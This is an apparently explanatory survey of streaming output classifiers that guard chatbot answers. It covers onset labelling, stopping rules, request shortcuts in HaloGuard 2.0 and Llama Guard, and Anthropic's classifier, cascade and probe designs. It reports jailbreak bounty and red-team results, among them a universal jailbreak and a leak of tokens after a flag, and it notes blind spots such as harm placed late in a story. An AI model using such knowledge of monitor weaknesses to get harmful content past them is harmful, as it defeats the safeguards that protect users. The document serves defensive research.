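Suppose a student asks about a toxic compound and the answer opens by saying that a chemist would first need certain things to make it. The answer could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a procedure. Lenin and colleagues point out that such an ambiguous opening makes two errors possible that don't exist when a classifier judges finished answers. The system can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part.

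Their training labels depend on the *onset*, the point in an answer where its content first becomes harmful. If the first 199 tokens of an answer are background and a procedure begins at the 200th, those 199 tokens get the label "safe" and the rest get "unsafe". Anthropic's method would label every token in the answer harmful. In answers that change from safe to unsafe, HaloGuard 2.0's loss also gives the tokens within 16 of the onset five times the normal weight in the main round of training and three times in a later round, because the classifier learns from these tokens when to act.

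According to Lenin and colleagues, the makers of the Qwen models use a third way to produce labels for their streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream. For each opening of an unsafe answer, the developers sample many continuations and have another guard score them. They then look for the shortest opening from which most continuations turn out unsafe, and a language model confirms the choice.

The choice between whole-answer and onset labels depends on whether the operator would rather risk stopping an answer too early or too late. A classifier trained on whole-answer labels can stop an answer before the procedure starts if the opening gives it away, but it is more likely to interrupt a harmless lecture that opens the same way. A classifier trained on onset labels doesn't learn to react to background, so it normally acts only after some harmful text has appeared. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge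 that in every harmful answer their guard catches, the tokens between the onset and the stop have already been released. They advise operators who can't accept this for the most severe topics to hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it. Late detection matters most for short answers, since a one-sentence harmful answer might be complete by the time the system reacts.

Onset labels are also harder to produce. For most of the training data, a language model quoted the first harmful passage word for word, and a program then searched for the quotation in the answer. For a later corrective set, the team generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so it knew exactly where the harmful text began. The team needed this set partly because the main set gave the classifier few chances to learn about timing. Only 2.2% of the harmful answers in the main set had any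 safe text before the onset, compared with 51.2% in the corrective set. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on a collection with only one label per answer, so its training treats every harmful answer outside English as harmful from the first token.

### Turning scores into a stop

The simplest rule stops an answer as soon as one token's score reaches a set threshold. It reacts fast, but one stray score is enough to trigger it. HaloGuard 2.0 instead stops an answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. The table applies both rules to six invented scores.

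| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Running maximum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Single threshold of 0.70 | continue | continue | **stop** | | | |
| HaloGuard 2.0's rule | continue | continue | continue | continue | continue | **stop** |

The single threshold stops the answer at the third token. HaloGuard 2.0's rule lets it continue, because the third token's score of 0.72 is below 0.975 and the token before it scored only 0.10. The fourth token drops to 0.40, so the count restarts with the fifth, which scores 0.71. The sixth token is the second high score in a row, so the rule stops the answer there. A score of 0.50 on the sixth token would have let the answer continue. Both rules would have stopped it at the third token if that token had scored 0.98.

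Waiting for a second high score helps if the 0.72 was a false alarm, perhaps caused by a technical word in a lesson. But if the harm began at the third token, waiting lets the user see three more tokens of it. In both cases, the decision is final once the rule has stopped the answer.

Requiring a longer run of high scores would filter out more false alarms, but it would miss any harmful answer shorter than the run. Lenin and colleagues therefore considered only rules that could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. They note that rules requiring long runs do well on standard tests because such short answers are rare there, so missing them hardly affects the overall score. Their multilingual version requires three tokens in a row, each scoring 0.675 or above. On the invented scores, it would not have stopped the answer by the sixth token.

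The team chose the values 0.975 and 0.70 by searching on the same six test sets it uses to report its results, which would normally inflate them. To measure the effect, the team chose the values on half of each test set and scored the other half. The average F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. Choosing a separate threshold for each test set would have added about three points, but an operator can't do that because nobody knows in advance which kind of answer is coming.

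Streaming can make a guard less accurate. In scores collected by Lenin and colleagues, the streaming versions of Qwen3Guard are 2.5 to 3 points lower than the versions that read the whole answer, at each of three sizes. This loss isn't inevitable, since HaloGuard 2.0 roughly matches the best guards that read the whole answer, although its developers ran that comparison themselves. Speed is less of a problem, because the guard scores one token while the chatbot is writing the next and causes a delay only if it is slower than the chatbot. On one high-end graphics chip handling 64 answers at once, each new round of scores took about 24 milliseconds.

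### Fixed rules, rules read at run time, and general models

Anthropic's classifiers and HaloGuard 2.0 learn their policy from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples have in common, because it never receives the policy itself. If the policy changes, the developer has to make new examples and retrain the classifier.

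The gpt-oss-safeguard models, by contrast, take the policy as input each time they judge a text. They write out their reasoning, so an operator can see why a lesson was flagged. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or subtle harms, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where quality matters more than speed. The company's own safety reasoner works the same way, and in some recent launches this kind of reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

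*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a much smaller and faster guard that also takes its rules at run time. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, and the model reads the question and the text in a single pass. If *a* and *b* are the raw scores the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", the final score is

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

and the guard flags the text when *s* reaches 0.5. A school could ask, for instance, whether an answer gives working steps for making a restricted chemical.

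The developers trained the guard to base its answer on the question by pairing the same text with different questions. For a message encouraging arson, the correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a related harm that the message doesn't contain. A model that had only learned to recognise harmful text would answer "yes" to both. The guard reached an F1 of 91.3% on a test whose categories the developers designed separately from the training categories. However, language models wrote the test examples to fit those categories, and real answers rarely fit categories so neatly.

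Other guards let the operator choose whether the model replies immediately, for speed, or reasons first. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a small model that has both modes and accepts a custom policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a similar range of modes and a built-in list of harms that the operator can extend.

The third option is to give a general-purpose model the policy in a prompt, without special training. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares this with gpt-oss-safeguard. In the hardest test, each model had to apply several policies to a text at once and counted as correct only if it got every one right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. On a public set of chatbot queries, however, GPT-5 had a slightly higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard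 (81.0% against 79.3%). Special training helps a model of a given size apply written rules, but a strong general model gets close without it.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions, instead of only category names, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On randomly chosen posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 from written rules and 0.59 from examples of earlier decisions. A version of Llama Guard scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and supplying the full policy didn't close the gap. So a guard trained heavily on one set of harms may not apply a different set well, even though the original Llama Guard takes its categories as part of the input.

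These results come from social media posts, but Llama Guard was made for chatbot answers. Only 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so the F1 scores depend on about 27 posts.

Anthropic compared its classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, or with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run, adding an estimated 23.7% to the cost of the unguarded model. The test covered one narrow subject for which Anthropic had made a great deal of training data. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

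The case for a fine-tuned streaming classifier is strong for a short list of severe, stable dangers such as chemical weapons. The rules rarely change, the training data is worth the expense, and the system has to act before the answer is complete. A guard that reads the policy makes more sense for rules that vary, such as those on violence in fiction. But Lenin and colleagues report that gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and the Nemotron guard all judge finished answers, so an operator who uses one has to make the user wait or accept that some text will appear before the verdict.

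### The attacks of 2025

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers in three ways, each measuring something different. The tests all involved models that are now old, and they used an input classifier and an output classifier together, so the results can't be attributed to the output classifier alone.

The earliest test was a bug-bounty programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that would get most or all of the questions answered. Anthropic estimates, partly from participants' own accounts, that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted got all ten questions answered with even half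 the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine reports got past six questions at that standard. When Anthropic required full detail, no report got past five.

In this test, skilled people tried and failed to find a single method that worked across a whole field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for any company to sell. Participants also got paid for reaching half the detail, so they had little reason to push further. The questions varied a lot in difficulty, with over 30 reports succeeding on the easiest and only four on the hardest, so a different choice of ten questions could have given a different result.

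One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

Anthropic also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its own training to refuse, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The drop from 2% to 0.5% is the closest these tests come to measuring the output classifier's contribution, and it suggests that the classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The 14% rate is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the safeguards.

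The automated test used new classifiers, which were trained on the chemical-weapons constitution and blocked far fewer ordinary requests. Anthropic reported that they cut the success rate of its 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts combined known techniques with new ones, some of them aimed at classifiers, and no single technique got answers to all ten questions. The test measured how much of a large and varied set of attacks the defence blocks. It couldn't measure how well the defence withstands people who adapt their prompts after a failure, because its list of prompts was fixed.

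In a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours in total trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another came close to one, but had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the last question.

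The demonstration showed that a universal jailbreak against classifiers of this kind was possible, a question the bounty programme had left open. It is less reliable evidence of how long finding one would take in practice. Participants could use an automatic grader to check immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers in response.

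## Does the classifier read the answer or only the request?

An output classifier loses its advantage against wrapped requests if it judges the request instead of the answer. A request that passed for a lesson at the input stage would pass again at the output stage, however harmful the answer, and the classifier would block a safe answer to a teacher whose honest question sounds dangerous. Anthropic's first output classifier never receives the request, so it can't judge the request directly. HaloGuard 2.0 receives the request as context for the answer, and Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their guard relied heavily on the request.

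### How training data can reward a shortcut

The cause was the guard's first training set, in which only 2.2% of the harmful answers began with any safe text. The compliant answers came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start complying immediately. At the first token, a guard has almost no information except the request, yet the correct label for nearly every harmful answer was already "unsafe". The label switched from safe to unsafe partway through in only 3,122 of 478,532 answers (0.65%). So a guard could do well by labeling the answer based on the request and keeping that label to the end.

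By a rough calculation, a guard could reach an F1 of about 71% on the training data without reading the answers, by flagging every response to a harmful request. About 264,000 of the training answers responded to harmful requests. If nearly all of the 144,721 harmful answers were among them, this guard would catch nearly all the harmful answers, and about 55% of the answers it flagged would be harmful.

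Lenin and colleagues regard this as typical of answer collections, but other data looks very different. *Kelp* (2025), which presents another streaming guard, used a language model to find the first harmful word in each answer, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of cases. Part of the gap may come from what the two teams marked, since a harmful passage can start with "Sure, here is how", several words before anything that looks harmful on its own. Even so, the shortcut is probably a risk of certain training sets and not of output classifiers in general.

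### The matched-pair test

Ordinary test scores can't reveal the shortcut of judging only the request if the request usually predicts the label in the test set too. Pairs of nearly identical items can reveal it. *XSTest* (2023), a test of whether chatbots refuse harmless requests, contrasts killing a Python process (a running computer program) with killing a person. A chatbot that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless questions but fails the contrasting harmful ones.

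Lenin and colleagues used 332 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same request. One answer becomes harmful partway through, while the other stays safe. For the chemistry teacher's question, one answer might move from general explanation to purification steps while the other stays general. A classifier handles the pair correctly only if it flags the unsafe answer and not the safe one. The team finalized the set before making any corrective training data, and the requests don't appear in training.

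The table gives the results for the base guard, which was trained only on the first training set. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answers flagged | Base guard | A guard using only the request | Tossing a coin for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 46 pairs (13.9%) | none | 25% |
| Both | 152 pairs (45.8%) | all pairs with a suspicious request | 25% |
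| Neither | 134 pairs (40.4%) | all other pairs | 25% |
| Only the safe one | none | none | 25% |

The base guard did worse than random guessing. It gave both answers the same verdict in 286 of the 332 pairs. In 134 of those, it flagged neither answer. These pairs are the most worrying for wrapped requests, because the guard let a harmful answer through in full.

Lenin and colleagues emphasize the empty last row. The base guard never flagged the safe answer in a pair while passing the unsafe one, a mistake that an imperfect guard judging the answers should occasionally make. Both answers respond to the same request, so a guard that based its verdict on the request would treat them the same and could never get a pair backwards.

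This argument depends on the large number of ties, since a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either. It also doesn't show that the guard ignored the answers completely. A guard that used only the request would have separated no pairs, but this one separated 46, all in the right direction. A guard that reacted to alarming words would also produce many ties, because twins made in this way share their topic and much of their vocabulary.

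The timing of the flags is better evidence. On the unsafe answers, the base guard's median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset, when the text was still harmless. An intermediate version of the guard showed the same pattern on standard test sets, where 37.4% of its false positives came within the first three tokens. Its score at the first token was 0.59 for safe answers that it went on to flag and 0.24 for those it did not flag. Lenin and colleagues say that only the request can explain this gap. An opening word such as "Sure" might contribute a little, but the first three tokens contain very little else for a guard to judge.

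### Three kinds of false positive

A safe answer can set off a guard for different reasons, and each needs different training data to correct it.

| False positive | Example of a safe answer that the guard flags | Training data that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Near a policy edge | An explanation, for defenders, of how a type of software attack works | Harmless answers on sensitive topics at many levels of detail, and safe twins of harmful answers |
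| Triggered by a word | An answer that uses "crack" as the name of a pastry | Ordinary answers, and answers that use alarming words innocently |
| Triggered by the request | A refusal, or a general explanation, after a request that sounds harmful | Safe and unsafe answers to the same request, and harmful answers that open safely |

In overall figures, false positives triggered by the request look like general overcaution, so a developer might try to fix them by training on more harmless answers about sensitive topics. Lenin and colleagues report that this doesn't work. The likely reason is that those answers come with harmless requests, so the classifier can treat them as further examples of what a harmless request looks like. The requests came from the pool built for the team's earlier input classifier, which includes 155,769 harmless counterparts of harmful requests, according to *HaloGuard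 1.0*. These counterparts teach an input classifier to ignore keywords, but they may also make the request a more reliable clue to whether the answer is harmful when used to train an output classifier.

The first training set contained at least 119,000 safe answers to harmful requests. Many were presumably refusals, which a classifier can learn to recognise by their wording without learning where a general explanation turns into a procedure. The set had no pairs of safe and unsafe answers that differed only in how much they would help someone cause harm.

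### Twins, late harm and averaging

To fix the guard, Lenin and colleagues collected its mistakes, set aside those they attributed to wrong labels or policy differences, and sorted the rest into types. These included flags triggered by words or requests, answers that refuse and then comply, understated harm on everyday subjects such as property crime and drugs, and very short harmful answers. They then generated 106,043 new answers covering each type, about half of them harmful.

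An initial attempt shows why the corrective set needs both safe and unsafe answers. The team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. For a guard against chemical weapons, the lower false positive rate would not be worth that loss of recall. In the final set, every safe answer is paired with an unsafe one that responds to the same request in similar words and at similar length, and differs only in giving uplift.

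Another early version took the safe and unsafe answers in each matched pair from different language models. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six standard test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this discrepancy to the guard being able to separate the two models' answers by style, and they afterwards had the same model write both answers. A guard can therefore also pass a matched-pair test by a shortcut, so a high score on one is convincing only if results on other tests improve too.

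*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies a related method to small language models that grade answers. It keeps the request and the grading criterion fixed and adds an answer with the opposite label. In its worked example on safety, the original answer supplies illegal instructions and the added one is a refusal. The judge has to use the answer to label both correctly, but it can do so just by recognising the refusal. Two answers that both respond at length to the request are harder to tell apart, and the difference between them is closer to that between a chemistry lesson and a recipe.

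The corrective set also changed where harm begins. About half of its harmful answers open with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. A guard that gives a high score from the start because of the request is now penalized on every token of that opening. It would have had no such penalty on most of the earlier harmful answers.

The team trained a copy of the base guard on the corrective set, and the copy learned to use the answer. But it did worse than the base guard on the six standard test sets. In one early round, its average F1 was 69.1, against 72.8 for the base guard. A guard trained from scratch on both sets together reached 70.7. Lenin and colleagues explain that the copy's scores had bunched together, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before.

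Their solution was to average the two models. Both have the same architecture, so each of the roughly 0.8 billion parameters θ in one has a counterpart in the other, and the released guard uses the midpoint:

θ_released = ½ θ_base + ½ θ_corrective.

Averaging produces a single model that is no slower than either of the originals. It restored the spread of the scores and kept most of the correction, but the averaged model was worse than the corrected copy at catching harm that starts partway through an answer. In an earlier round, the equal average had an F1 of 81.0, compared with 76.3 for the corrected copy alone. But its *onset recall*, the team's measure of how well a guard catches such late harm, was 47.6%, compared with 72.6% for the corrected copy.

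That loss is serious for the cases this guard is supposed to catch, because a procedure inside a story or a lesson will often come after harmless scene-setting. Lenin and colleagues suggest that operators who care more about early detection than about overall F1 could give the corrected copy more weight in the average. They publish neither a matched-pair score nor an onset recall for the guard they released, so we don't know how far it still depends on the request.

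### What the repair improved

The released guard's macro F1, its unweighted average F1 across the six English test sets, is 83.6, compared with 72.8 for the base guard. Across all 12,347 test answers, the false positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3% (from 1,465 false positives to 912), and the miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. Moving a threshold could not have lowered both rates.

The table gives five of the test sets. On the sixth, XSTest-Response, both error rates fell as well.

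| Test set | F1 before and after | False positive rate before and after | Miss rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6 → 96.4 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 15.5% → 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7 → 81.7 | 28.5% → 17.7% | 31.2% → 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 72.3 → 83.0 | 26.0% → 18.3% | 32.5% → 19.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 → 83.5 | 27.7% → 27.0% | 23.9% → 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 58.9 → 71.9 | 14.1% → 4.9% | 28.7% → 30.1% |

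WildGuardTest matters most here because it includes adversarial requests, written to get past a model's safeguards. The guard's F1 on it rose by 13 points after the repair, entirely because false positives on harmless answers fell from about 198 to 69. The guard got no better at catching harmful answers. Of about 282, it missed roughly 81 before the repair and 85 after, a difference that could easily be chance. Missing 30% of harmful answers is still a poor result, and the team has made this test set the main target of its next round of corrections.

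The team's input classifier, by contrast, has an F1 of 95.9 on the requests in WildGuardTest. The labels differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but Lenin and colleagues conclude that adversarial requests are easy to flag while harmful answers to them are hard to detect. This would also explain why a guard learns to rely on the request when its training data allows it.

The overall gain may be overstated, because the developers ran these tests themselves and drew the seeds for the corrective set partly from the base guard's mistakes on the same six test sets. They kept copies and near-copies of the test items out of training, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of error found in those tests. The held-out check on the guard's stopping rule doesn't remove this problem, because the training data had already drawn on mistakes from the full test sets. As Lenin and colleagues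 acknowledge, the matched pairs also favour any guard trained on the corrective set, because both came from the same pipeline.

HaloGuard 2.0's average of 83.63 is practically level with the 83.57 scored by the two best versions of Qwen3Guard that judge finished answers, though those models are five to ten times larger. It leads by a wide margin on HarmBench and SafeRLHF but trails the best guard on each of the other four sets by 3.6 to 9.3 points. The team hasn't tried the method on a model with more than 0.8 billion parameters. A larger model might make better use of the answer from the start, or it might learn the same shortcut from the same data.

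### The same shortcut in other guards

Independent researchers found signs of the same problem in Llama Guard. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests and replaced every answer with a single space. A blank answer is harmless, so a guard that judges answers should always call it safe. After safe requests, the first three versions of Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63%. After unsafe requests, the average was 29.0% for the first version, 21.5% for the second and 16.4% for the third. By this measure, each new version depended on the request more than the one before.

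With a blank answer, though, the guard has nothing else to judge, so it may use the request in a way that it wouldn't if there were a real answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety test in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, avoided this by giving Llama Guard 3 the same real answers with and without the requests. Where a harmful request had drawn a safe answer, the guard labelled both as harmful in 4% of cases when it saw the request with the answer and 1% when it saw the answer alone. Where both were harmful, it labelled the request harmful but the answer safe in 16% of cases when it saw them together and 26% when it saw the answer alone. The paper calls this reliance on the request "shortcut reasoning". On these figures, the shortcut helped the guard catch more harmful answers than it added false alarms, but it would fail whenever a harmful request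 looked innocent.

In the same test, when a safe request had a harmful answer, Llama Guard 3 got the pair of labels wrong over 99% of the time, often calling both safe. These misses look like that failure, but the request can't be the main reason for them, because withholding safe requests made little difference to the verdicts on the answers. Some of the cases are also debatable, because the benchmark counts ambiguous requests as safe and ambiguous answers as harmful.

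The available evidence on streaming guards concerns when they flag an answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares two such guards, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard and a model called SCM-7B, on 300 answers in which people had marked the harmful words. Both tended to flag an answer before the harm began, as HaloGuard's base guard did. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing guard, who attribute the early flags to keywords and overfitting rather than to the request. Early flags alone are consistent with either explanation. A test set described in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) is better suited to telling them apart. One part follows an unsafe request with a safe refusal to test whether a guard reacts to the request. Another continues a safe opening safely, and a third places the harm after background or disclaimers.

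Training data can also make a classifier rely more on the answer. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on their collection of requests and answers, in which the request is a poor guide to the label. They tested each classifier with and without the answer, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.885 with both texts and 0.052 with the request alone, barely above the 0.036 expected from guessing. The other four scored between 0.38 and 0.51 with the request alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the answer added. Llama Guard 3 relied heavily on the request in Liu and colleagues' test, which suggests that this reliance comes from training and that different training can remove it.

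The test with the request alone exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because all five classifiers were trained on requests and answers together. High scores also do not show that a classifier can recognise a usable procedure. For four of the five, most of the gain from including the answer came from the first tenth of its text. In a collection where most answers to malicious requests are safe, the opening words often show whether the model is refusing or complying, and a classifier could do well on that alone. The opening words do not show this when the answer is a story that begins with a chemist in a laboratory.

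## Judging the request and the answer together

A developer can rule out the request shortcut by withholding the request from the classifier, as Anthropic did with its first output classifier. But some answers make no sense on their own. "Yes, the second one, but for twice as long" could be about boiling eggs or about a dangerous reaction. An answer in a long role-play may likewise depend on something the user set up many messages earlier.

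If the classifier receives the request, it may judge the request and ignore the answer. It may also accept the framing and allow a purification procedure because the user says she teaches chemistry. Ideally, it would use the request only to interpret the answer.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Anthropic replaces its separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer in the context of the request and the conversation. The classifier first scores the request alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the chatbot writes, the classifier scores each small batch of new tokens together with the request and everything written so far. The system stores its calculations for text it has already processed, so each new batch takes little extra computation.

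Testers had found ways past the older pair of classifiers, which judged the request and the answer separately. Some requests became recognisably harmful only once the chatbot began to respond, and some disguised answers looked harmless without the request. A single classifier that reads both texts can relate the answer to the request.

That deals with answers whose meaning depends on the request, but it is less clear whether it prevents the request shortcut. Anthropic gave the exchange classifier no special training because its ordinary input classifier already judged exchanges well. A model trained to judge requests seems especially likely to use the shortcut, and Anthropic publishes no matched-pair test that would reveal it. Its robustness tests couldn't reveal it either, because they count a blocked attack as a success whether the request or the answer triggered the block.

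Any mistakes the shortcut caused would be refusals of harmless exchanges. Anthropic set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. This limits how readily the classifier can react to requests in general, but WildChat presumably contains few requests for lessons on toxic compounds.

### What the attackers found

To compare the designs, Anthropic ran a bounty programme much like its first. This one had eight forbidden questions instead of ten, and a top reward of between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. An answer again counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. An attack that got more than five such answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

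Some systems received far more attacks than others, so Anthropic reports vulnerabilities per thousand queries. It counts only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, which leaves out people who were using the free access for something else.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
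| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.01871 | 0.00885 | 0.00878 | 0.00505 |
| Attacks in the programme that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |

With the exchange classifier, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability per 113,000 queries instead of one per 53,000. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack that got all eight questions answered against the separate classifiers, and 100 hours on the only such attack against the exchange classifier.

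The counts are small enough for chance to matter. If the two designs were equally strong and vulnerabilities turned up at a constant rate per query, we would expect 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities to be in the exchange classifier, which received about a quarter of the combined queries. We would see two or fewer about one time in four. Pooling the three later systems, all of which judge the exchange, gives stronger evidence. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, and on the same assumptions, eight or fewer would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The difference between the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities and the production system's one is very weak evidence about which is stronger.

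Even if the improvement is real, access to the request may explain only part of it. In the older system, a model smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers, whereas the exchange classifier is a fine-tuned Haiku. Anthropic's earlier tests had found that larger classifiers generally catch more jailbreaks. The comparison did not include a Haiku-sized classifier that reads only answers, which would be needed to separate the two effects. The guarded chatbots also differed (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4), though Anthropic expects this to matter little. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones to practise on and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. The practice should have helped the attackers, but the new questions may have been harder.

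The bounty programme also missed an important weakness in the two-stage cascade. Expert testers outside the programme found a universal jailbreak, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's rate of 0.00878 does not reflect this weakness. Anthropic reports no universal jailbreak against the production system after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but that system received only about a third as many queries as the cascade.

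### The cascade and the probe

The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now processes every answer. Anthropic first reduced the compute with a *cascade*, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and escalates only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive one. The lightweight classifier can be allowed to flag many harmless chemistry lessons, because a flag only sends the exchange to the second classifier.

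In the two-stage version, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the average exchange uses about 0.33 units in the first stage and 0.10 in the second. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the compute, so it had the most room for further savings.

The production system uses a probe as its first stage. At every token, each layer of the chatbot's network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score *z*. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this score into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, which is above one half when the score is above 0. The activations depend on the whole conversation so far, so the probe also judges the answer together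 with the request. It adds little computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. For an openly available 27-billion-parameter model, Anthropic estimates that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

#### Smoothing and weighting

One alarming word can briefly push a score up, so in training Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens of a harmless lesson score −3 and the name of a poison scores 5. The average is

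(15 × (−3) + 5) / 16 = −2.5,

and the lesson continues. In use, the system replaces this window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges. With an ordinary loss, a probe would therefore receive a penalty for giving a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful answer, as Anthropic's first output classifier did. To avoid this, Anthropic weights the penalty at each position *t* by

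wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_T)),

where *zₜ* is the smoothed score and *T* is the number of positions. Positions with high scores count most.

If an answer had only two positions, an opening that scores −3 and a later passage that scores 3, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. If the answer is harmful, the low score on its opening hardly matters, and the total penalty is 0.06 instead of the 1.55 that equal weights would give. If the answer is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm, and the penalty is 3.04. The probe can thus score a page of background as harmless until a procedure begins, but one confident mistake on a harmless lesson adds a large penalty in training.

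Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers whose work it had never used for training. The smoothed, weighted loss did better than the running maximum used in Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them helped most. A probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

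#### An invented chemistry lesson

In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose a student asks for a lesson on how a class of toxic compounds harms the body. The probe reacts to the subject and gives the exchange 2.0, equivalent to an 88% probability of harm. The system escalates it. The classifier finds only general explanation in the answer and gives it −3.0, equivalent to about 5%. The final score is

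0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−3.0) = 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25,

or about 44%. Anthropic has not published its thresholds, so we can't say what the real system would do with this score. With a threshold of 0, the lesson would narrowly get through. If the classifier had given −2.0, the total would have been 0.20 and the system would have stopped the lesson, even though the classifier still considered it probably harmless. The classifier can overrule the probe only by being sufficiently confident.

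If the answer later turned to purification steps, both scores should rise and the system could still stop it. An answer that never triggers the probe is a greater risk, because the classifier then could not block it. This might happen if the chemistry stays in the background of a story.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. This fits the relative compute figure of 3.5, because the first-generation classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

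### Screening by topic and judging by intent

OpenAI's monitoring also has a first stage that uses little compute and a second that uses more, but its first stage detects particular topics, while Anthropic's detects harmful exchanges. As of the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI runs two types of topic classifier, one of which uses the chatbot's activations. If any of these classifiers flags a conversation, it goes to the safety reasoner.

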